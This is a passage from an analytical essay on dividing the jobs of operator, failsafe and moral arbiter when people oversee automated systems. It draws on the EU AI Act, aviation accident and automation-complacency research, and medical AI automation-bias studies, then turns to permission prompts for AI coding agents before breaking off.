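The second person's effect is hard to judge because Uber made other changes too. It installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds, turned the factory-fitted braking back on, cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour and improved the driving software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian without human help. Better software would have prevented this crash more reliably than any division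 of work between people.

### Rules that require a second person

Finance and computer security have long had a rule, called separation of duties, against letting one person control a whole sensitive process. In a typical accounts department, one employee enters a supplier's invoice, another approves the payment and a third compares the bank statement with the books. An employee who wants to pay a fake supplier then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake goes through only if more than one person misses it. A software company may bar programmers from approving the release of their own code, or administrators from deleting the logs of their own actions.

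Software can enforce part of this rule by rejecting an approval that comes from the same account as the request. But AI agents often act through people's accounts. If an agent can use both the account that requests payments and the account that approves them, the records will show two people even though one agent did both.

Separation of duties deals mainly with independence and incentives, and it cannot make the second person pay attention. It also divides a process into steps, which may not match Scharre's three jobs. The person who approves a payment might only be checking the amount, as a failsafe would, or might also be deciding whether the organisation should spend the money, as a moral arbiter would.

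The EU's AI Act has a rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. Under Article 14(5), in the European Commission's current text, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border forces are among the most obvious users of such systems.

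The Act does not require the two people to have different jobs. One recital, an explanatory statement at the start of the law (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that automatically logging their separate verifications could be enough. So the rule provides a second failsafe, who may catch a false match that the first one missed. It does not require either person to consider whether acting on a correct match would be justified.

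These duties are not yet in force. They will apply to remote biometric identification from 2 December 2027 because it is an Annex III use. The amending regulation of July 2026 sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for the high-risk systems covered by Annex I, which are tied to EU product-safety law.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

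Whether Article 14 covers an AI agent depends on what the agent does. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note that the Act never defines "agent", but agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. They classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but not an ordinary coding agent. An accounting agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 would probably not cover the research lead's agent while it only answers her mail, but it would if she had it rank candidates for a job.

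Even then, the two-person rule would not apply, because it covers only biometric identification. A single recruiter could tell a screening agent what the post requires, watch for its mistakes and decide whether each rejection is fair. The Act would require the employer to ensure that the recruiter had the necessary competence, training and authority, but would still allow one person to do all three jobs.

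## What aviation shows

Airlines have long divided cockpit work between two people, and psychologists and accident investigators have studied how well this works. They have learned a lot about how the jobs of operator and failsafe affect each other, but much less about the job of moral arbiter.

### The pilot flying and the pilot monitoring

The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or by telling the autopilot what height, speed and route to follow. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, and speaks up if something is wrong. The captain and first officer often swap these roles on alternate flights, but the captain remains in command.

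For most of a flight, the autopilot moves the controls. The pilot flying is still an operator, who must give the autopilot the right instructions, but is also a failsafe, who checks that it follows them. The pilot monitoring is a failsafe for both the autopilot and the pilot flying.

Aviation applies the independence argument by dividing the jobs, because people can miss their own mistakes. According to the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), pilots should check their own actions, but a second person provides redundancy. The first officer also monitors the captain's decisions, because the captain has the final say.

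The pilot monitoring has other work too, such as talking to air traffic control and reading out checklists. In 35 of 107 incidents that crews reported to a confidential NASA scheme, the pilot who was not flying was too preoccupied with other duties to catch a colleague's error in time. In 13 of these, the pilot was looking down, usually to do paperwork or program the flight computer. All the incidents in the sample involved competing tasks, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it does show that a second person appointed as failsafe doesn't help much when busy with something else.

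### Does operating make people worse at monitoring?

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this directly. They had 40 people use a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants had to do two tasks by hand and supervise a computer doing a third.

- *Tracking*: participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window.
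- *Fuel management*: they switched pumps on and off to keep two tanks at the right level.
- *System monitoring*: the computer watched four temperature and pressure gauges and corrected any malfunction it detected. Participants had to notice the malfunctions it missed and press a key to correct them.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, gives the details of this design. The study tested 24 adults, with 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block, and for others it caught nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Participants had ten seconds to notice a malfunction before it corrected itself.

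People whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of its failures. Those whose automation stayed at one level of reliability caught far fewer, and whether that level was high or low made no significant difference. When the computer stopped detecting any malfunctions for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer than the others.

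In the 1993 paper, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability varied. But they could monitor poorly when they also had manual work to do. This is good evidence that the operator's and failsafe's jobs compete for attention.

But manual work alone did not cause the problem. The people with variable automation had the same joystick and fuel tanks, and they still caught most of the failures without neglecting the manual tasks, on which the groups performed about equally well. The problem came from combining manual work with automation that behaved consistently. The researchers suggest that people who see a machine behave the same way every time form a view of it early and stop questioning that view.

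The instructions may also have affected the results. According to the 1992 report, the researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel management because the monitoring would be automated, but also to watch for failures. Some participants may have been following the first instruction rather than becoming complacent. This cannot explain the difference between the groups, which received the same instructions, but it may have made the overall effect of the manual tasks look larger.

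The failures were also far more frequent than in a real cockpit. An airline would not keep using a system that missed one malfunction in eight. The researchers thought complacency might still be a problem with automation that was more than 99% reliable, but they did not test this. With failures that rare, the vigilance decrement might also make people bad at monitoring even when it was their only task.

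In another experiment in the 1992 report, the computer took over some of the manual work. People then noticed out-of-range gauges faster, but the benefit shrank with practice. People may therefore learn to combine operating and monitoring, at least when both are fairly simple.

In a later study, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They were worse at detecting automation failures when they had more to do, and they overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm attracts attention, so the research lead would probably find it easier to notice that her agent had wrongly flagged a harmless email than that it had let a dangerous one through.

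Across 18 related experiments, automating more of a task generally improved routine performance, but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. This harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this pattern among professional operators in realistic simulators, though critics have attributed this to the study's design. It is therefore unclear how far the laboratory results apply to experts.

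### Monitoring failures in 37 accidents

The NTSB's 1994 study examined 37 major accidents (one officially an incident) involving professional crews at US airlines between 1978 and 1990. Investigators had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in all of them. The study identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents.

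In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident, and in another 12 the error had contributed. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, cites a similar finding from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards. ICAO found that crews had not monitored properly in half of 24 accidents in which they flew working aircraft into the ground.

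Pilots were especially likely to leave bad decisions unchallenged. Tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach instead of climbing away to try again, made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of those that went unchallenged. Most of these unchallenged decisions were failures to act. The NTSB suggests that it is hard to know when to object to inaction, so a first officer may wait and hope that the captain will act soon. The first officer may also worry that questioning a decision will look like questioning the captain's authority, whereas few captains would mind a reminder about a forgotten switch.

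The investigators could not tell whether the monitoring pilots had failed to notice the errors or had noticed and kept quiet. A clearer display might help a pilot who missed an error but would do little for one who was afraid to speak. The NTSB recommended mandatory training in how crews work together, including how to monitor and challenge each other.

The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. The NTSB did not draw a conclusion from this. One possible reason is that it is harder for a first officer to correct a captain than for a captain to correct a first officer. Another is that flying leaves captains with less attention for decisions. In a NASA simulator study that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when the other pilot was. This suggests that the operator's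 job can interfere with decisions as well as monitoring.

The study doesn't show how well monitoring works overall. If a first officer points out a mistake and the captain corrects it, there is usually no accident to investigate. Monitoring may have prevented many more accidents than the 31 in which it failed.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected while the aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet. The captain had left for a scheduled rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were at the controls.

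The pilot flying suddenly had to control the aircraft by hand. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings had been wrong for less than a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. This is the takeover problem that Bainbridge described. Scharre points out that the damage an automated system can do depends partly on how long people take to understand a failure and decide how to correct it. In this case the autopilot had already stopped, and the pilots' response turned a brief instrument fault into a disaster.

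The pilot monitoring noticed part of the problem. He told his colleague that they were climbing and should go back down, and he repeatedly called the captain. Later he briefly took control, but the pilot flying took it back without saying so. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not work out what was happening in time either.

The aircraft's design made monitoring harder. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so one pilot could not feel what the other was doing. When the measured speed became very low, the computer treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It came back when the pilot flying the plane lowered the nose, the right response, so he may have thought he was making matters worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Airbus's and Boeing's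 approaches to cockpit design and concludes that neither is necessarily perfect. It also finds that interfaces can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

The accident is better evidence about lost or missing skills than about role interference. The crew had divided the jobs, and a third pilot joined them before the end, but none of the three clearly understood what was wrong.

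### Überlingen

A different problem arose in the mid-air collision near Überlingen in southern Germany, where two failsafes gave opposite instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the danger less than a minute before they would collide and told the Tupolev to descend.

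Seconds later, the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems, known as TCAS, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller orders the opposite. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends, which works only if neither crew does the reverse. The controller sees radar information that may be several seconds old, and at Überlingen he did not know what instructions TCAS had given the pilots. A crew that follows TCAS must tell the controller, who then stops giving the crew conflicting instructions until the danger has passed.

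The German investigators found that international guidance on TCAS before the collision was incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's own manuals gave its crew reasons to put the controller's instructions first. It would therefore be unfair to say the pilots simply ignored the right answer.

The priority rule is a good argument against always letting the human overrule the machine. But TCAS has a narrow task, and pilots may still disregard its instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft. The rule also works because designers and regulators decided beforehand which failsafe takes priority, since two pilots with a few seconds left could not have worked out which one had the better information.

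Role interference probably contributed as well. The controller was covering two workstations while the colleague who might have helped him rested outside the room, an arrangement the company's managers had tolerated at night. His work as an operator, guiding a delayed aircraft towards another airport, took attention away from his work as a failsafe for two others. He was also struggling with a telephone system that was partly out of service for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring him, but could not get through.

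### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers and airlines are interested in whether one pilot could do more of the work alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into two possibilities. In extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would be alone at the controls for part of the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, there might be only one pilot for the whole flight.

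EASA's reasons for studying the idea were advances in automation, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the industry's needs. Airlines could save considerably on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. Supporters can also point out that the cruise is usually quiet and the autopilot does most of the flying.

A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre did the research, and EASA published the final report in June 2025. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the report's conclusion that equal safety between extended minimum crews and normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated". AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between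 pilots. Existing cockpit technology could not reduce these risks enough.

Only the loss of cross-checking is directly about combining the jobs. A lone pilot could fall asleep or have a heart attack even if the autopilot did all the operating and the pilot only had to monitor it. The findings therefore support having a second pilot, but the need to separate operating from monitoring is only part of the reason. They also do not show that smaller crews would be more dangerous, only that equal safety has not been demonstrated. Still, a regulator deciding whether to permit something new can reasonably put the burden of proof on those who want the change.

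EASA has paused work on rules for these operations. It will reconsider extended minimum crews only after developers have built and tested "smart cockpit" systems, as AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports. Such systems would help manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an automatic backup, taking over part of the monitoring pilot's job, including watching the other pilot. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the agency had already moved its target date from 2027. Airbus was expected to continue its own research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

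Pilots' unions welcomed the pause. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and wants at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since unions want to protect jobs and airlines want to save on wages. But drowsiness is a real risk. In a survey of 7,200 pilots, 76% said they had briefly fallen asleep involuntarily on duty in the previous month (The Brussels Times, *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds*, 2026). A pilots' association commissioned the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Even if the true figure were half as high, leaving one pilot alone for hours would be risky without a reliable way to wake that pilot or take over.

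On 29 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for a crew of two (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). Regulators still allow single-pilot flying in many small aircraft designed for one pilot.

### The captain's power to refuse

A captain who refuses to take off or diverts to another airport is usually acting as a failsafe, although this resembles the moral arbiter's power to say no. Refusing to fly with a faulty engine or through a dangerous storm is meant to prevent an accident. The airline, passengers and crew all share that aim, so the captain has little need to judge whether the flight is justified.

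Some of a captain's decisions require moral judgement. If a passenger becomes seriously ill, the captain may have to weigh that person's chance of survival against the disruption to everyone else and the risk of landing at an unfamiliar airport. Some captains have refused to carry people being deported. A captain might do this because a distressed passenger could endanger the flight, or because they think the deportation is wrong. The captain's authority rests mainly on safety, so the official reason for a refusal may not show which judgement the captain made.

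None of the experiments or accident studies measured whether flying or monitoring makes pilots worse at such judgements. The NTSB's figures on unchallenged decisions come closest, but they concern decisions that endangered the aircraft rather than decisions that wronged someone. Combining the jobs may also be unusually easy in civil aviation, because pilots share the danger with their passengers. The aircrew over Kosovo, by contrast, had to consider people on the ground whose danger they did not share.

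Pilots who have the authority to refuse a flight also don't always feel free to use it. In the fatigue survey, more than half of the pilots admitted to flying when they felt too exhausted to fly safely, and only one in three said they routinely reported being too tired to fly. Many feared consequences at work. Pilots who hesitate to refuse a flight when their own lives are at stake may find it even harder to refuse one for someone else's sake.

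## What medicine shows

Moral questions come up far more often in hospitals than on routine flights, and the people who answer them often don't run the equipment. Medical researchers have also measured how well doctors perform when they work with an AI system that is sometimes wrong.

### Life support

In Scharre's life-support example, machines keep the patient alive and people judge whether that should continue. But people at the bedside also act as operators and failsafes.

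A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe unaided. Doctors and nurses choose its settings, clear the breathing tube and treat the underlying illness or injury. They are operators, because the ventilator would not keep the patient alive for long without them. The nurse who answers an alarm is a failsafe. Switching the machine off would not make the patient safe, so if it breaks down, the nurse has to squeeze air into the lungs by hand until a replacement arrives.

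A patient who can decide may refuse the ventilator. This differs a little from the moral arbiter's usual job, because the patient is judging what the treatment does to their own life. If the patient is unconscious, someone else has to decide. In much of the United States, this is a relative or a person the patient appointed, guided by what the patient would have wanted. In England, doctors usually decide what is in the patient's best interests after consulting the family, and a court can settle disagreements.

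In an emergency, doctors often start a ventilator before anyone has time to think about it. It then keeps running unless someone stops it, so whoever decides for the patient has something like a standing veto. Some doctors and families agree to try the treatment for a few days and then review it, so continuing also requires a decision.

The moral arbiter here depends on the operators for information. A family needs to know the chances of recovery to judge whether to continue, and they learn this from the doctors giving the treatment. Those doctors may be too hopeful after weeks of effort, or too pessimistic if another patient needs the bed. Excessive pessimism is especially hard to detect. If doctors predict that a patient with brain damage will not recover and then withdraw treatment, the patient dies and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. A second opinion from a doctor who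 has not treated the patient can help, but only if that doctor examines the patient as well as reading the treating doctors' notes.

### When the AI gives radiologists the wrong answer

Mammograms, or breast X-rays, are a good way to test whether a system's help makes people worse at checking it, because researchers can find out later which women had cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

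When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the inexperienced radiologists, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the researchers had made up the suggestions, that real products err much less often and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The figures also compare good suggestions with bad ones, so some of the gap may come from good suggestions helping the radiologists rather than bad ones misleading them.

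*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised a false alarm.

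Without AI, the readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the system missed, compared with 39% with AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with AI. The system's false alarms did not make the readers less accurate. Without AI, they correctly cleared 21% of the healthy women whose images the system wrongly marked, and with AI they cleared 39%.

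One image may help explain this. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when they read it unaided, but only two did after the system marked three areas on it. The system scored those areas only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. The supervisory experiment by Foroughi and colleagues showed the same pattern, and a likely reason is that a false alarm shows people where to look.

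False alarms can still mislead beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries on scans. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of cases rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

The British experiment was small, and the readers always used AI in the second round, so the order may have affected the results. It also included far more AI errors than ordinary screening would. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a study, with equal numbers of women with and without cancer, in which 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and looked longer at the areas that contained cancer. The two results are compatible because a system that is usually right can improve a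 reader's overall performance while making the reader worse at catching its mistakes.

Wrong advice may mislead people as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. A second person who sees the first person's conclusion may therefore be a poor check. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them deliberately wrong suggestions. But the trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

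In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues give users of AI agents much the same advice.

Some software failures are invisible even to an attentive doctor. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they had no easy way to discover these rates. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, emergency doctors use software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and a senior radiologist audits their decisions. Safety officers also watch for changes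 in the software's performance, so they could find patterns that nobody treating individual patients could see.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. The doctor then acts as an operator by steering the camera and removing growths, and as a failsafe by watching for any the system misses.

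Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the system turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

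Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less motivated and focused without it. But the total number of colonoscopies also rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani says the heavier workload might explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

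The doctors' results with AI add to the doubt. They found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted colonoscopies, which is also below the earlier rate, although this difference could have been due to chance. A change in the patients or the workload could have lowered both rates, or the doctors could have become less careful in general, with or without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a slightly different measure from the one in the Polish study.

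| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI, and their rate after losing it did not differ significantly from their original rate. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. AI had not helped them, so they may never have relied on it, which would explain why losing it had little effect. The trial could also have missed a modest effect, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

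Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about the doctors' skills but less so about oversight, since a failsafe has to be alert while the system is in use.

### Moving the second reader

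In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, the second as a failsafe for the first. The MASAI trial tested using AI to help decide which mammograms needed a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

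*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds that were either missed or not yet visible at the previous screening.

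| Result | Standard reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. The AI group had fewer large or invasive interval cancers, but the researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance.

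The trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, meaning the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm. In a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel finds it somewhat reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. This makes it less likely that overdiagnosis fully explains the extra cancers, but does not rule it out.

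MASAI is much larger than the experiments with wrong suggestions and took place in ordinary screening, so it is better evidence about the overall effect of working with AI. But the radiologists may still have shown automation bias, missing some cancers that the software failed to mark while finding a larger number that it did mark. Women whose cancers get a low score may be worse off, because they also lose the second reader. When researchers applied the software version used in MASAI to earlier mammograms, 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found received a score of 10, so about one in eight would have had only one reader. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5%.

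Another arrangement keeps the AI and the radiologists apart. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than two radiologists alone. It keeps the readings more independent than MASAI's arrangement does, but both radiologists still have to read every mammogram.

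In MASAI, a person still read every image, and people decided which women to call back. The trial therefore supports concentrating human failsafes where the risk is highest, rather than removing them. The research lead could try something similar by having software rank her agent's drafts by risk and reading only the riskiest. But she may never hear about a harmful email that gets a low score, whereas the Swedish researchers could find the cancers that screening missed by waiting two years.

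### Who may declare a donor dead

Organ transplantation creates a conflict between the interests of two patients. In one common form of donation, doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop and declare death a few minutes later. The organs deteriorate during the wait, so a surgeon whose patient will die without a new liver has a reason to want death declared quickly.

Transplant rules therefore assign declaring death and transplanting organs to different doctors. In 1968, the Harvard committee that proposed criteria for brain death recommended that doctors who declare a death take no part in transplanting the organs. The model law behind most American states' donation statutes forbids the doctor who determines the time of death from helping to remove or transplant the organs. Under the World Health Organization's guiding principles, that doctor also should not be responsible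 for the recipient's care.

In organ donation, the doctor who declares death works mainly as a failsafe, checking that the patient has died before surgeons remove any organs. The moral arbiter's decision comes earlier, when the family and doctors decide whether to withdraw life support. Hospitals usually try to settle that question before anyone discusses donation with the family, so that another patient's need does not influence it.

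There is little direct evidence of how well the separation works, because nobody could ethically run an experiment in which transplant surgeons declared some of their own donors dead. Error rates would also not measure whether the rule reassures potential donors, who may refuse if they suspect that doctors will give up on them too soon. The Harvard committee wanted to avoid even the appearance of self-interest.

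A rule about who declares death does not cover how doctors treat a patient who is still alive. In 2006, a California transplant surgeon was in the room when doctors withdrew a potential donor's life support. Prosecutors accused him of ordering excessive doses of drugs to hasten the death. The patient lived for several more hours, no one took his organs, and a jury acquitted the surgeon in 2008.

In July 2025, the US Health Resources and Services Administration reported on 351 authorised organ donations that did not go ahead, all handled by an organ procurement organisation in Kentucky. The agency found worrying features in 103 of the cases and said that at least 28 patients might not have been dead when the procurement process began. A safeguard may have worked in some cases, since none of the donations took place. But the findings suggest that pressure from the transplant side can affect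 a patient well before death, even when a different doctor declares it.

### Who may recommend stopping a trial

The investigators who run a clinical trial are its operators. They recruit patients, give the treatments and record what happens. They may also have spent years developing the drug, and the company paying for the trial may make a lot of money from it. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The board sees how each group of patients is doing while the trial is running, and the investigators normally do not.

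Besides controlling bias, this secrecy helps keep enrolment going. If the investigators learned halfway through that a drug seemed to be working, they might hesitate to enrol patients who could receive a placebo, and the trial might then end without a reliable answer.

A clinical trial's monitoring board acts as a failsafe when it looks for unexpected harm, and as a moral arbiter when it judges whether the evidence of benefit is now so strong that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. That judgment means weighing the interests of people in the trial against those of future patients, who would gain from more certain results. The board usually only makes recommendations, and the sponsor or the trial's leaders decide. But a sponsor would struggle to justify ignoring a warning that patients were dying.

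The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows that such a board can catch harm that a patient's own doctor could miss. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. In April 1989, the trial stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, on its board's advice. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The harm became clear only when someone compared the two groups, because a doctor treating one patient would have seen the drugs suppress the irregular heartbeats and could have blamed a later death on the heart disease.

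The trial is strong evidence for comparing results across many patients, but weaker evidence for independence, because the investigators might also have stopped it if they had seen the same figures. Green, Fleming and O'Fallon addressed independence more directly in 1987 by comparing trials from two American cancer research networks. The network that routinely showed interim results to its investigators had more trouble with falling recruitment and with trials ending before they gave a clear answer. The comparison was small, and the networks may have differed in other ways.

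An independent board can also stop a trial too soon. In 2010, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. The trials that stopped early reported considerably larger benefits on average. A treatment can look better than it is for a while by luck, and a trial that stops at that moment can exaggerate the benefit. Boards therefore usually agree on strict statistical thresholds before they see any results, although they can still use their judgement when the results cross one.

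### Slower decisions about one patient

Most of these safeguards need time. A family can take several days to decide about a ventilator, and a monitoring board may meet every few months. The research lead's agent works too fast for a separate person to consider each reply as carefully as a doctor considers a declaration of death. In faster medical work, such as colonoscopy, the doctor mostly acts as both operator and failsafe, much as the research lead does.

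The monitoring board is easier to copy, because it reviews results in batches and sets its thresholds beforehand. A colleague who reviews the research lead's sent mail each month could work the same way, and recommend suspending the agent if confidential files had gone to the wrong people. But a trial records the same few outcomes, such as death, for every patient. An inbox has no standard outcomes like these, so someone would first have to decide what to measure.

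Bedside decisions also concern one identifiable patient. The staff can examine the patient, and relatives can describe what the patient would have wanted or demand a second opinion. An agent's actions may affect many people whom its user has never met and who often do not know that a decision is being made. The doctoral student whose thesis depends on the unpublished results cannot object to the agent's reply to the journalist, because she does not know that the journalist has written.

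## What deployed AI agents show

Developers who use coding agents are in a similar position to the research lead. One person sets the task, watches for mistakes and is responsible for the result, often while doing something else. Their work leaves better evidence than hers because the software can record each permission request and the person's response.

### What the agent asks its user

Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code pauses for human approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or connect to the network. The overseer's job depends on the request.

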